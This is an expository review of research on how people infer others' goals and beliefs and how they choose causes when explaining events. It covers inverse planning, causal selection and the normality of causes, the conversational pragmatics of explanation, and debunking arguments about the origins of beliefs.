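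Infants seem to make a rough version of this inference. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but put more effort into reaching one. The infants then expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach.

Older infants also expect agents to save effort. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds on average when an agent chose the harder of two ways to reach the same goal, compared with 8.1 seconds when it chose the easier one. But infants may not apply this idea to helping. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports that 12-month-olds looked longer when an agent took a pointless detour, but gave no sign of understanding that helpers try to make things easier for someone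 else.

Adults can infer a mental state even when they haven't seen the action. For example, they may infer from an open door that somebody left in a hurry. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger model such inferences in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*. Their model first reconstructs what the person probably did, then infers the mental state from that. It matched participants' judgements better than a simple alternative that drew conclusions directly from the clues.

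### Which belief to mention

Anyone who knows what the woman believes still has to choose which belief to mention. She probably believes that café A is open, that it sells coffee and that the street has a pavement, but only one of these is a good answer to "what is she thinking?"

In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with a computer game in which a player needs coloured keys, some of them in closed boxes, to open doors and reach a treasure chest. The game had six maps with three versions each, and in many versions the player had a false belief and had to change plans. After watching each version, 41 participants in the United States ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one.

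The researchers used inverse planning to score each statement on three factors. *Accuracy* was the probability that the player had the belief, given their actions. *Informativity* was how much a listener would learn from the statement if they could see the game but had not drawn any conclusions from the player's moves. *Causal relevance* was how much the belief affected those moves. The researchers measured this by asking whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and whether they would have acted this way with it. They also adjusted for how normal the belief was in the circumstances.

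Suppose the player walks to box 1. "The player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" explains why. "The player believes box 2 is empty" may also be true and new to the listener, but someone who believed it would not necessarily go to box 1.

Causal relevance predicted people's average rankings best, with a correlation of 0.81. Accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.36, informativity alone 0.43, and the two combined 0.68. Adding both to causal relevance raised its correlation only to 0.82. The rankings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.94, so people were attending to something that the model did not include.

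The result does not show that people care little about accuracy, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose plausible statements, which left accuracy less room to make a difference. They also asked participants which statements felt most natural "when you see the player's actions". That wording may have drawn attention to beliefs that explained the actions, although the researchers tried not to present the task as explanation. They also fitted each factor's weight to the same rankings they used to evaluate it, which probably inflated all the correlations somewhat. But causal relevance did so much better than accuracy or informativity alone that the fitting is unlikely to explain the difference.

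### Too much calculation, and too much sense

The café example had four combinations of belief and preference. With ten cafés, each of which the woman might think is open or closed, there would be 10,240, each needing its own plan. People can't work through all of these when they glance at someone crossing the street. Defenders of inverse planning can reply that the model describes which conclusions the evidence supports, and that people may reach similar conclusions by shortcuts.

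Some evidence suggests that people take shortcuts when they infer goals. Wertz and German describe earlier experiments in which a character looks for a toy where she left it, not knowing that someone has moved it. If another object was there, adults who had to answer quickly agreed that she wanted that object, even though the story said she had come for the toy. Her search already had a good explanation, so an ideal observer would have had little reason to add another. Adults seem to treat approaching an object as a sign of wanting it. But people partly correct for this. In Wertz and German's new experiments, preschoolers and adults gave such explanations less often when the story stated what the character was looking for.

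People also don't always act sensibly. The softmax rule allows for random slips, but many mistakes are systematic. In one of Ying and colleagues' scenarios, the player walks to box 3 although box 2 is closer. People readily said that the player thought the red key was in box 2 or box 3. The model gave this a low score, because a rational player with that belief would have checked the nearer box first. Similarly, if the woman is daydreaming and turns left only because that is her way to work, the model will infer that she wants to visit café A. Lowering the sensitivity would make the model less confident, but it would also infer less from the actions of people who were paying attention. Some researchers are instead building models of agents that plan only a few steps ahead or make other human mistakes.

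### Theory or simulation?

Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how an observer predicts what someone with a certain goal would do, such as how likely they are to turn left. According to *theory theory*, people use general knowledge about minds, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. According to *simulation theory*, they imagine being in the other person's situation and see what they themselves would decide. For example, if a friend's stomach rumbles, an observer using a theory infers that the friend is hungry and will therefore go to the cafeteria. An observer using simulation imagines being hungry, finds that she wants to go to the cafeteria, and attributes that intention to her friend.

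In inverse planning, the observer could judge how probable an action is under a given goal and belief by using a theory of how people plan, or by simulation, which means running her own planning on pretend goals and beliefs. Simulation needs no separate theory of planning, but it should go wrong when the other person makes decisions differently from her. She also has to repeat it for each goal she is considering, since imagining one goal does not show whether another would explain the action better.

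Perner and colleagues reject both views. They object that theory theory treats people as following regularities, like inanimate objects, and leaves out whether their actions make sense. Against simulation, they point out that someone who imagines being followed through a dark park may start walking faster, but knows that her imagination is the cause. They find it unlikely that people imagine themselves in other people's situations all day without noticing. A simulationist could answer that the process is usually unconscious, but would find the story of the sweets harder to explain. A child who imagined being the mother would remember putting the sweets on the high shelf and know that her daughter couldn't reach them, so the child should answer correctly.

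### Habits, traits and roles

The philosopher Kristin Andrews, in *Pluralistic Folk Psychology*, thinks that all these accounts exaggerate how often people reason about beliefs. People can usually predict each other from personality, stereotypes, social norms and past behaviour. When a regular customer orders her usual coffee, the barista starts making it without considering what she believes. Even the chocolate test may not require understanding belief, because a child could pass it by having learned that people look for things where they left them.

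In an early study by Andrews, experimenters asked children to explain their answers to such tests. No three-year-olds and only 15% of four- and five-year-olds said anything that could count as mentioning a belief. Most just described the situation. Perner and colleagues would also expect this of the younger children. But children may be able to use an idea before they can put it into words, so the study is weak evidence about how they reached their answers. Andrews also cites experiments in which adults took slightly longer to answer questions about what someone believed than questions about where an object was, which suggests that they had not already worked out the belief.

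Inverse planning can account for habits by including them in P(goal). If the woman goes to café B on 95% of mornings, one left turn raises the probability of A only from 0.05 to 0.28, and a second raises it to 0.74. But on most mornings, an observer could ignore her turns, guess B and be right. Much of the apparent success of mind-reading might come from such guesses. The experiments with food trucks and keys cannot show how much, because they use strangers with no history, which leaves participants little to go on except the actions.

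Andrews suggests that people explain an action by beliefs and motives mainly when it is out of character. Even then, if they want nothing more to do with the person, they may just call him a monster. In her view, giving someone's reasons comes close to justifying what he did, which is why people can be angry at anyone who looks for a terrorist's reasons. Consistent with this, Malle and colleagues found that observers gave more reasons when trying to make someone look good. But people in those studies rarely cited stable traits, so Andrews's view is more convincing about how people predict behaviour than about how they explain it.

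If a woman leaves a party at half past nine, the host will probably not wonder why if she always goes home then. But if she is usually the last to leave, the host may think about what she wanted and what she believed would happen if she stayed.

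## Which of the many causes do people mention?

Suppose the host does ask, and a friend tells her about the early shift. The answer is true, but so are countless others. Under the plain counterfactual test, even the meeting of the woman's parents is a cause. An explanation names only one or two causes, and people largely agree on which ones. Psychologists call this choice *causal selection*.

### Rather than what?

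Which causes people mention depends partly on the contrast in the question. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same manager, and Ann resigns. Someone who asks "Why did Ann, rather than Bob, resign?" wants to know how the two differ. Perhaps the manager humiliated Ann but has always been polite to Bob. Someone who asks "Why did Ann resign rather than complain?" wants to know how her options differ. Perhaps the company ignores complaints. Neither answer fits the other question, because the company would ignore Bob's complaints too, and the humiliation gave Ann as much reason to complain as to resign.

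A *contrastive explanation* explains why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule is, roughly, to name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the alternative. Oxygen fails this test because Ann and Bob were both breathing it. Speakers may convey the contrast by stress alone. For example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be a question about Adam or about the apple, depending on which word the speaker stresses. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) takes this example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

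People often ask "why?" without implying any particular contrast. In 1986, the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that listeners then compare what happened with what normally happens, and pick out whatever was abnormal. This reinterprets Kelley's model of how people explain John's laughter. The abnormal element is John if hardly anyone else laughs at the comedian, or the comedian if John laughs at hardly any others. Similarly, the woman always wants enough sleep but rarely has an early shift, so her friends mention the shift.

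### The professor and the pens

An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and the philosopher Ben Fraser tested the effect of breaking a rule. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. But both groups take pens, despite her reminders. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

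Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each person had caused the problem, and they agreed much more strongly that the professor had. Both acts were common and both contributed to the shortage, so participants apparently singled out the professor because he had broken a rule. Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, got a similar result with a modified story that varied whether professors were allowed to use the pens. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.32 when he was not allowed to use them and 3.70 when he was. These averages are from 71 people, after the researchers excluded 55 who failed a comprehension check.

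Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby tested the effect of the rule against the effect of frequency. In their version, professors always took pens and assistants never did, so the assistant's act was the unusual one. Participants still tended to say that the professor was the cause and the assistant was not.

*The good, the bad, and the timely* points out that the professor's act both broke a rule and had a bad effect, either of which might have influenced the ratings. A later experiment included a story in which someone breaks a rule with a good outcome (a car starts). Participants still saw the rule-breaker as more of a cause than someone who had done the same thing legitimately, but the difference was smaller than when the outcome was bad. This suggests that the rule-breaking and the bad effect probably both matter.

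### A measure of causal strength

That experiment comes from Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, who proposed a formula for how strong a cause seems. They assume that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives. Sometimes people imagine that the cause was absent, keep everything else as it was, and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. If it would not, the cause was *necessary*. At other times they imagine that the cause was present, let the circumstances vary, and ask whether the outcome would still follow. The more reliably it does, the more *sufficient* the cause is. People find normal events easier to imagine, so they spend more time on sufficiency if the cause is normal and more on necessity if it is abnormal:

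strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is the probability that people imagine the cause as present. Icard and colleagues assume it is higher for common events and for permitted ones, though they do not say exactly how frequency and permissibility combine.

Suppose that an outcome has two causes, one with a probability of 0.1 and the other with a probability of 0.9, and both occur. If the outcome needs both, each has a necessity of 1. Each is sufficient only if the other is present, so its sufficiency is the other's probability:

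- Rare cause: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Common cause: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The rare cause seems much stronger. This is why people say that a lit match caused a forest fire, and don't mention the oxygen.

If either cause is enough by itself, neither has any necessity, because the other would have produced the outcome anyway. Both have a sufficiency of 1:

- Rare cause: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
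- Common cause: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Now the common cause seems stronger. Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had predicted this reversal, so they tested it. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. In one version the detector goes off only if two people are there, and in another one person is enough. Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. A second experiment used stories in which the cause was likely or unlikely instead of permitted or forbidden. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that this cause produced the outcome.

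| Experiment | Both needed: abnormal cause | Both needed: normal cause | Either enough: abnormal cause | Either enough: normal cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (426 people) | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequencies (370 people) | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Abnormal causes got higher ratings when the outcome needed both causes and lower ratings when either was enough, as the formula predicts. The reversal was less than a point in both experiments.

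The formula also implies that the normality of one cause can affect how strong another seems. In an earlier experiment by Kominsky and colleagues, Alex wins a game if a coin lands on heads and two dice add up to more than a certain number. Participants gave the coin less credit if the roll needed was very unlikely (more than 11) than if it was almost certain (more than 2). When either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win, the likelihood of the roll had no detectable effect on the coin's rating. The formula predicts both results.

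It also predicts that, when an outcome needs two causes, breaking a norm raises one cause's score more if the other cause breaks a norm too. Suppose one cause's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Its score rises from 0.91 to 0.99 if the other cause has a probability of 0.9, but from 0.19 to 0.91 if the other has a probability of 0.1. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in two studies, one with 1,000 participants about moral rules and one with 3,000 about whether things were working properly.

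In 2023, Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas published a rival model in which people imagine many variations on what happened. A cause seems strong if changing it tends to change the outcome across those variations. In simple cases like these, its strength is the correlation between the cause and the outcome. If people imagined each cause as often as it normally occurs, the rare cause above would score 0.94 and the common one 0.10 when the outcome needs both. The scores would be reversed when either is enough. So the two models usually predict that people will pick the same cause.

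The two models make different predictions about Alex's coin when either the coin or the dice could win the game. In the older model, the coin scores 0.5 however easy the roll is. In the newer one, the coin should seem weaker if the roll is easy, because Alex would nearly always have won without it. Participants' ratings of the coin favour the older model here. Quillien and Lucas assume that people mostly imagine situations close to the real one, which makes the predicted difference smaller but does not remove it. But their model better explains why people would want to pick out strong causes, which are the ones worth changing if someone wants a different outcome, even when the circumstances are a little different next time.

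Participants in these experiments knew what had happened, but someone explaining a friend's behaviour may have to guess which causes were present before choosing one to mention. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) gave 284 people both tasks together. They inferred the unseen causes from the evidence, and their choices showed familiar signs of causal selection but also differed from the predictions in important ways. Models of causal strength may therefore predict ordinary explanations less accurately than they predict ratings of known causes.

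### Cause or culprit?

When people say that the professor "caused" the problem, they may mean that he is to blame for it. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, think that people usually mean this when they say that a person caused something. To test this, they distinguished between what is unusual for people in general and what is unusual for that person. If participants are judging responsibility, other people's habits should matter little, because "everybody does it" is a poor excuse, but the person's own habits should count against them. For example, people may blame a jaywalker more for causing an accident if she jaywalks every day.

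The results fitted both predictions. In the largest study, 760 people read one of 16 versions of the pen story. They were more likely to say that someone caused the problem if that person habitually took pens, and it made no difference whether other people in the same job did. This counts against Icard and colleagues' formula, which implies that a habitual act should seem like a weaker cause when the outcome needs both acts. The effect remained after Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story to remove the delay before the receptionist needed a pen. Readers of the original might have assumed that a habitual pen-taker took several more during that delay.

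Schwenkler and Sievers also asked their participants whether the professor took a pen. Their story said only that he and the assistant had gone to look for one, so participants had to infer the answer. "Took" is also a causal verb, but the rule made no difference, with average agreement at 5.82 when he was not allowed to take a pen and 5.97 when he was. In further experiments, Schwenkler and Sievers found that rules affected judgements with other causal verbs mainly when the verb sounded negative. They admit that the comparison in the pen story is imperfect, since the shortage depended on two people, while the professor could take a pen by himself.

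Blame cannot easily explain why breaking a rule makes Billy seem *less* of a cause when one person is enough to set off the detector. It also cannot explain the results with coins and dice, since people don't blame them. People probably have a general tendency to select causes in roughly the way the formula describes, but judgements of responsibility also affect their answers when they are asked who caused something bad. The famous pen story is a poor way to study the general tendency because it involves both.

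### What the listener needs

People usually explain things to somebody. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to give as much information as the listener needs but no more, to be relevant, and to be clear. In 1990, Hilton applied these maxims to explanation. In his *conversational model*, a speaker works out what caused an event and then mentions whatever fills the gap in the listener's knowledge. If the host already knows about the shift and still looks puzzled, a friend might add that the woman lives an hour away.

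Harding and colleagues give the example of Alice, who comes back from a work trip with a tan. When Bob asks why she is so tanned, she says that she was just in Rome. If Bob did not know about the trip, this is a good answer, and he can work out that it was sunny and that she spent time outside. It is a worse answer if he already knew where she had been, or if he knows that it rained in Rome all week.

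Because speakers choose causes in predictable ways, listeners can learn more from an explanation than its literal content. Suppose Billy and Suzy are both in a room when the motion detector goes off, and a caretaker says that it went off because of Billy. If his listener knows that the detector goes off only when two people are present, she can infer that Billy's presence was more unusual than Suzy's. If she knows instead that Billy is rarely there and Suzy always is, she can infer that the detector needs two people, because the caretaker would more likely have mentioned Suzy if one person were enough. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found that people make both kinds of inference, whether the unusual person is rarely there or is breaking a rule by being there.

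Such inferences can help people learn how something works. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants saw random draws from urns and tried to work out the rule that determined the outcomes. They came closer to the rule when they also heard which draw someone had selected as the cause than when they saw only the outcomes or heard other information about which draws were causally relevant.

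### The neighbour's thatched roof

Harding and colleagues turned these ideas into a mathematical model. In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof, asks why the house burned down. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them matters for fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only the thatch matters, only the drought does, a fire needs both, or either is enough.

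The model starts with a *literal listener*, who takes "because of the thatch" to mean only that the thatch was one of the causes. This rules out the possibility that only the drought matters, so Bob's confidence that thatch can cause fires rises from 75% to 100%. "Because of the drought" would rule out the possibility that only the thatch matters, and his confidence would fall to 67%. A cooperative *speaker* predicts these effects and chooses her answer by weighing how good a decision it will lead the listener to make against how long or complicated it is. If both the thatch and the drought contributed, both answers are true, but she should mention the thatch, unless Bob is deciding whether to cancel a bonfire, in which case she should mention the drought. A *pragmatic listener* considers why the speaker chose that answer and may draw further conclusions from it.

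In this model, the quality of an explanation is how much it improves the listener's decisions on average. A true explanation can have a negative score if it misleads the listener. An explanation also has to name a cause. Someone who learns that a man takes birth control pills may become less surprised that he isn't pregnant, but the pills are not the cause.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard observe in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* that "because it had a thatched roof" is a good answer even though Bob could already see the roof. This is a problem for an influential definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which requires an explanation to state something the listener did not already know. In the communicative model, Bob learns that thatch causes fires, although the speaker mentions only a particular roof.

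Most people who ask "why?" are not facing a specific decision that the speaker knows about. For these cases, Harding and colleagues imagine the listener playing a game in which he has to pick one factor and try to change the outcome by changing it, in circumstances that vary from round to round. Suppose again that an outcome has a rare cause (0.1) and a common one (0.9). If the outcome needs both, changing the rare cause makes a difference whenever the common one is present, which is 90% of the time, while changing the common one makes a difference only 10% of the time. If either is enough, the figures are reversed. So the best factor to pick is the one that seems stronger according to Icard and colleagues' formula.

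This weakens one of the arguments in the 2017 paper. Icard and colleagues thought that conversational accounts could not explain why abnormal causes seem weaker when either cause is enough, and took the reversal as evidence that normality affects causal thinking itself. But a speaker who wants to help her listener control the outcome would show the same reversal. People may think about causes this way even when alone, because it helps them too. The conversational model also applies only to a speaker who knows the facts and wants only to help, so it does not cover the host who blames an early shift to spare her guests' feelings.

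### "Because" and "caused"

Many of these experiments asked whether one thing caused another, and researchers often treat the answers as if they were about explanations. In *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, Vasil and Lombrozo (2022) doubt that "C caused E" and "E because C" are interchangeable. Their example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor in Vienna. About 10% of women who gave birth in one clinic died of fever, compared with less than 4% in another. Mothers begged to go to the safer clinic, so they seem to have accepted that the choice of clinic made a difference. But nobody could explain why until Semmelweis discovered that doctors in the first clinic were carrying matter from corpses on their hands after autopsies.

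Vasil and Lombrozo gave participants pairs of facts with no obvious connection. In one pair, some coastal residents were raising twins and some had noticed an approaching tsunami early. A table showed how closely the two went together. Some participants also read about a possible mechanism, in which parents of twins get used to spotting small differences and so notice subtle changes in the sea. Participants then rated either how strong the causal relationship was or how good an explanation it made, from 1 to 9.

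In the second experiment, ratings of causal strength rose from 2.59 when the table showed no relationship to 7.46 when it showed a strong one. Ratings of the explanation rose less, from 2.76 to 5.74. Describing the mechanism raised ratings of the explanation more than ratings of causal strength, by about 1.0 compared with 0.4. This difference was not reliable in the first experiment, perhaps because that experiment began by training participants to read tables. It appeared again in the third, where ratings of the explanation rose by about 2.1 and ratings of causal strength by about 1.4. Telling people that some mechanism existed, without describing it fully, had inconsistent effects.

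Both kinds of judgement responded to both kinds of information, so the difference is one of degree. Vasil and Lombrozo link it to the idea of explanation for export, because knowing a mechanism helps people judge what will carry over to a new case. Nobody could have worked out from the Vienna death rates alone whether swapping the buildings would help, but someone who knew about the doctors' hands would expect washing to help and swapping buildings not to. In another of their experiments, learning about a mechanism helped people generalise to unfamiliar cases more than learning about a correlation did. For the woman at the party, "she had an early shift" is a better explanation once the listener understands that she needed sleep and lived far away.

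### Simple or complete?

Mechanisms make explanations longer, but people are thought to prefer simple ones. In experiments that Lombrozo published in 2007, participants diagnosed an alien that had two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that caused one each. People tended to prefer the single disease even when two diseases were more likely. For example, if each of the two diseases independently affects one alien in ten, one in a hundred has both. If the single disease affects one in two hundred, the pair is twice as likely.

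This preference may be reasonable when people don't have such numbers, because two independent coincidences are usually less likely than one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, argue that people use simplicity partly as a sign that an explanation is probable. But the diagnoses show that people can keep relying on simplicity when they have better evidence.

People often prefer everyday explanations that give more detail. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* reports that Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate real explanations collected from Reddit. The ratings did not show the expected preference for simplicity. In a controlled follow-up, participants read an explanation that gave either one of two possible mechanisms or both, and the results again went against a preference for simplicity.

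These findings are easier to reconcile if the simplicity of an explanation depends on more than its length. Pacer and Lombrozo found in 2017 that people care less about the total number of causes in an explanation than about how many of them are left unexplained. Mentioning that the woman needed sleep makes the explanation of her early departure longer, but her need for sleep follows from the shift, so it adds no unexplained cause. Mentioning that she also had a headache and had quarrelled with her cousin would add two. The alien's second disease is also superfluous, since one disease already accounts for both symptoms. A second mechanism in an everyday explanation, however, may tell readers something that the first one left out.

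This does not fully explain the follow-up by Zemla and colleagues, because two mechanisms can have separate origins. People may have assumed that both contributed, or that someone who knew about both was better informed. Neither assumption would make the longer explanation more likely to be true, because two uncertain claims are no more likely to be true together than either is alone. A friend who mentions a shift, a headache and a quarrel to the host may sound as if she knows the woman well, but she could be wrong about any of the three.

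## How do people explain what someone believes?

People often explain an action by citing a belief, but they also ask why someone has a belief. Suppose Tom thinks his new neighbour is a thief. One explanation is that his bicycle disappeared the week she moved in, and he has since seen a similar one in her hall. Another is that burglars broke into his home when he was a child, and he has been afraid of strangers ever since.

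The first explanation gives Tom's *grounds*, which are what he takes to show that the belief is true. Grounds can be poor, as here, since many people own similar bicycles. The second gives a cause that is not a ground. Tom doesn't treat his fear as evidence about the neighbour, and he may not notice its influence. This resembles the difference between reasons and other causes of behaviour, except that a benefit can be a reason to act but is not normally a ground for believing. An offer of £1,000 to believe that his neighbour was honest would give Tom an excellent reason to want the belief, but no evidence for it.

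The same fact can be a person's ground for a belief or merely a cause of it. If Tom's parents told him that newcomers steal, he may be relying on their word as evidence, or their talk may just have made him nervous. Jones (2002), in *Explaining Our Own Beliefs*, considers someone who says he would not think the earth goes round the sun if he had lived in another era. The speaker seems to attribute his belief to an accident of birth, but he may only mean that he would never have come across the evidence.

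Davidson's problem about two reasons arises here too, because Tom could have seen the bicycle and yet believe that the neighbour is a thief only out of fear. Jones suggests asking whether Tom would keep the belief if he lost the evidence. If he learned that the bicycle in the hall was not his and still thought the neighbour was a thief, his belief probably never depended on the bicycle. But as with actions, back-up causes can make this test fail, because fear might start to sustain the belief only once the evidence had gone.

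### What Tom can hardly say of himself

Suppose also that Tom's teenage son has sold things from the house before. If the neighbour did not take the bicycle, the son probably did, so Tom is relieved to blame her. A friend can say that Tom believes she is a thief only because the belief comforts him. But if Tom says, "She's a thief, but I only think so because it saves me from suspecting my son", he seems to be giving up the belief as he speaks.

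Under Jones's *First-Person Constraint*, the more convinced someone is that one of their current beliefs is due to something other than grounds, the weaker that belief becomes. The cause might be a benefit, such as comfort, or something with no benefit, such as resentment or upbringing. Jones means this as a claim about what people can do, not just about what is reasonable, and it applies even if the person's explanation of their belief is wrong.

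Tom can still say quite a lot under this constraint. He can say that he has no idea why he thinks she is a thief, or that he used to think so for his son's sake but now has proof. He can admit that many of his beliefs are wishful, provided he does not count this one among them, and he can even faintly suspect that this one is wishful too.

In the main argument, Jones compares beliefs with guesses, using an example from the philosopher David Owens. A quiz contestant can make a guess while knowing that she is answering now only because time is short. She could even pick her answer because a rival has already given the other one. But to believe something is to take it to be true, so if she thought she favoured an answer only because time was short, she would have to regard it as a guess rather than a belief. Similarly, if Tom decides that his opinion of the neighbour exists to protect his peace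 of mind, he can no longer regard it as an opinion about what she is like.

Religious faith is harder to explain. The essayist Montaigne wrote that people are Christians in the same way that they are Germans, because of where they were born. He seems to include himself. Jones reports that some contemporaries concluded that Montaigne was not a believer, but suggests he may have meant that living among believers makes people more open to God's grace. Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because of what they stand to gain, but he knew that the prospect of gain would not directly make anyone believe. He advised readers to take holy water and have masses said, and expected belief to follow.

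Jones thinks that if someone claimed to hold a belief only because of its benefits, listeners would assume the speaker was joking or did not really believe it. That may be true, but it makes the constraint hard to test, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not a real belief.

Loyalty may be an exception. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked two groups of American adults (122 and 225 people) about their own beliefs on questions such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. The morally better people thought a belief was, the more likely they were to hold it and feel justified in holding it, even after accounting for how much evidence they thought they had. This correlation does not show that people would explain their beliefs by citing the beliefs' moral value. But in further studies,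 people recognised that moral concerns had influenced their judgement and still approved of how they had reasoned.

Jones accepts that causes other than grounds can play some part. Tom can say that he has an opinion about the neighbour only because he misses his bicycle. He supposedly cannot explain in this way why he believes she is a thief instead of suspending judgement. But someone who knowingly demands less evidence before thinking well of a friend can give that kind of explanation, so the constraint looks too strict. The constraint is more plausible when the cause is comfort, because earlier research found that people deny wishful thinking. Tom could hardly admit that he blames the neighbour because it is a relief, but he might say openly that he won't believe it of his son.

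### From the origin of a belief to giving it up

A *debunking argument* uses the origin of a belief as a reason to abandon it. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, give the example of someone who believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, and then learns that she has a virus that makes its hosts believe this. The argument has two premises:

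1. The process that produced the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true.
2. Someone who learns this about a belief should give it up.

The argument does not show that sunlight is safe. If she has also read about skin cancer, she has separate evidence, and the first premise may no longer be true of her belief. Likewise, if Tom would have suspected any newcomer, his suspicion gives him no evidence about this one, but the bicycle in her hall still might.

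Philosophers argue about whether evolution debunks moral beliefs, since believing stealing is wrong might have helped people's ancestors whether or not it is wrong. Sigmund Freud explained religious belief as wishful thinking. Jones says that Freud did not intend this as an attack, but that believers naturally took it as one because they could not both accept the explanation and keep their faith.

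Plunkett and colleagues ran five experiments on whether ordinary people think this way. In the first four, participants read about Michael, who believed something about science, religion or morality, such as that germs cause disease or that there is a God. Michael then learned a scientific fact about people who have that belief or about his own brain. Participants said how his confidence should change, from −3 (much less confident) to 3 (much more).

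| Experiment | Participants | What Michael learned about the process | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | It goes with true beliefs | 1.36 |
| 1 | | It goes with beliefs on that subject | 0.83 |
| 1 | | It goes with false beliefs | −0.40 |
| 2 | 107 | It is working normally | 0.75 |
| 2 | | It is working abnormally | −0.06 |
| 3 | 258 | It is normal | 0.34 |
| 3 | | It is abnormal | −0.17 |
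| 4 | 196 | It is working properly | 0.39 |
| 4 | | It is defective | −0.45 |

The figures for abnormal processes in the second and third experiments were not reliably different from zero.

In the middle condition of the first experiment, Michael learned only that a certain brain area is active when people express beliefs on that subject. This is not evidence of whether the beliefs are true, but participants surprisingly thought he should become more confident. Plunkett and colleagues suspected that participants had assumed the area was working normally and had taken this as a sign that it was reliable. The second experiment supported this idea, even though participants read in the story that activity in the area had no connection with whether a belief was true.

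The third experiment extended the result from brain activity to genes, styles of reasoning and childhood attachment. The fourth separated two meanings of "normal", using brain activity linked to belief in God. The result depended on whether the brain system was "doing what it evolved to do", not on whether the activity was common or rare.

People therefore seem to treat proper functioning as evidence of truth, which is risky. If failing to spot a thief was much worse for people's ancestors than suspecting an honest stranger, a system for detecting thieves could work as it evolved to and still usually be wrong. Some philosophers think that evolution tends to produce reliable ways of forming beliefs, but others reject this.

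The effects were modest, and normal processes supported beliefs more consistently than abnormal ones undermined them. The third and fourth experiments excluded about half their participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including everyone who finished did not change the main results. More importantly, the stories mostly described processes that accompanied a belief, without saying that they produced it. None involved wishful thinking, so the experiments don't show how people would react to the claim that Tom's belief comforts him.

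In the fifth experiment, 539 people read about a newly discovered brain process linked either to belief in God or to atheism. They then answered questions such as whether they would accept the finding and whether other scientists should replicate it first. The 231 atheists were more sceptical of an explanation of atheism if it involved a malfunction, but more sceptical of an explanation of belief in God if it involved normal functioning. The 230 theists showed no reliable difference of this kind. Participants didn't have to say how the finding should affect anyone's confidence, so it is hard to dismiss the atheists' answers as an attempt to please the experimenters.

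### More than one kind of belief

If someone believes in a friend's innocence out of loyalty, Jones might say that it isn't really a belief. Alternatively, people may recognise more than one kind of belief. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, in *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, distinguish *epistemic* beliefs, which mainly serve to represent the world accurately, from *non-epistemic* beliefs, which serve purposes such as showing loyalty or managing emotions.

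In their first study, 383 American adults each read one of eight stories. In one pair of stories, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from a charity, but believes John did not do it. In one version, the rumour doesn't fit what Adam knows about John, but he would accept strong evidence. In the other, Adam wants to be a loyal friend and would have trouble accepting John's guilt even with strong evidence.

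Participants then chose between ways of describing the belief. Across all the stories, the non-epistemic versions made them more likely to choose "believes" over "thinks" (2.4 times the odds), to say that the character "decided to believe" the claim rather than "decided whether to believe" it (2.7 times the odds), and to describe a plain belief rather than a probability (1.7 times the odds). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how certain each character seemed.

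The second study, with 721 people, tested the reverse inference. For example, Alex says that there is alien life on Earth, while Blaine says that there is a 98% chance of it. Participants thought that Blaine was more likely to have followed the evidence and to change his mind if the evidence changed. In the third study, 740 people guessed which of two such speakers had taken a particular action. They tended to choose the one who sounded more certain, such as Alex. This tendency was weaker for an anonymous $1,000 donation to research on alien threats, which is wasted if there are no aliens, than for becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts.

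The evidence about choosing what to believe is the weakest. *Evidence for distinct cognitive attitudes of belief in theory of mind* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, asked more directly whether a character could choose his belief and found no reliable difference between religious and matter-of-fact settings. In both possible answers to the later question, the character had decided something, so the question could not show whether people think beliefs involve decisions at all.

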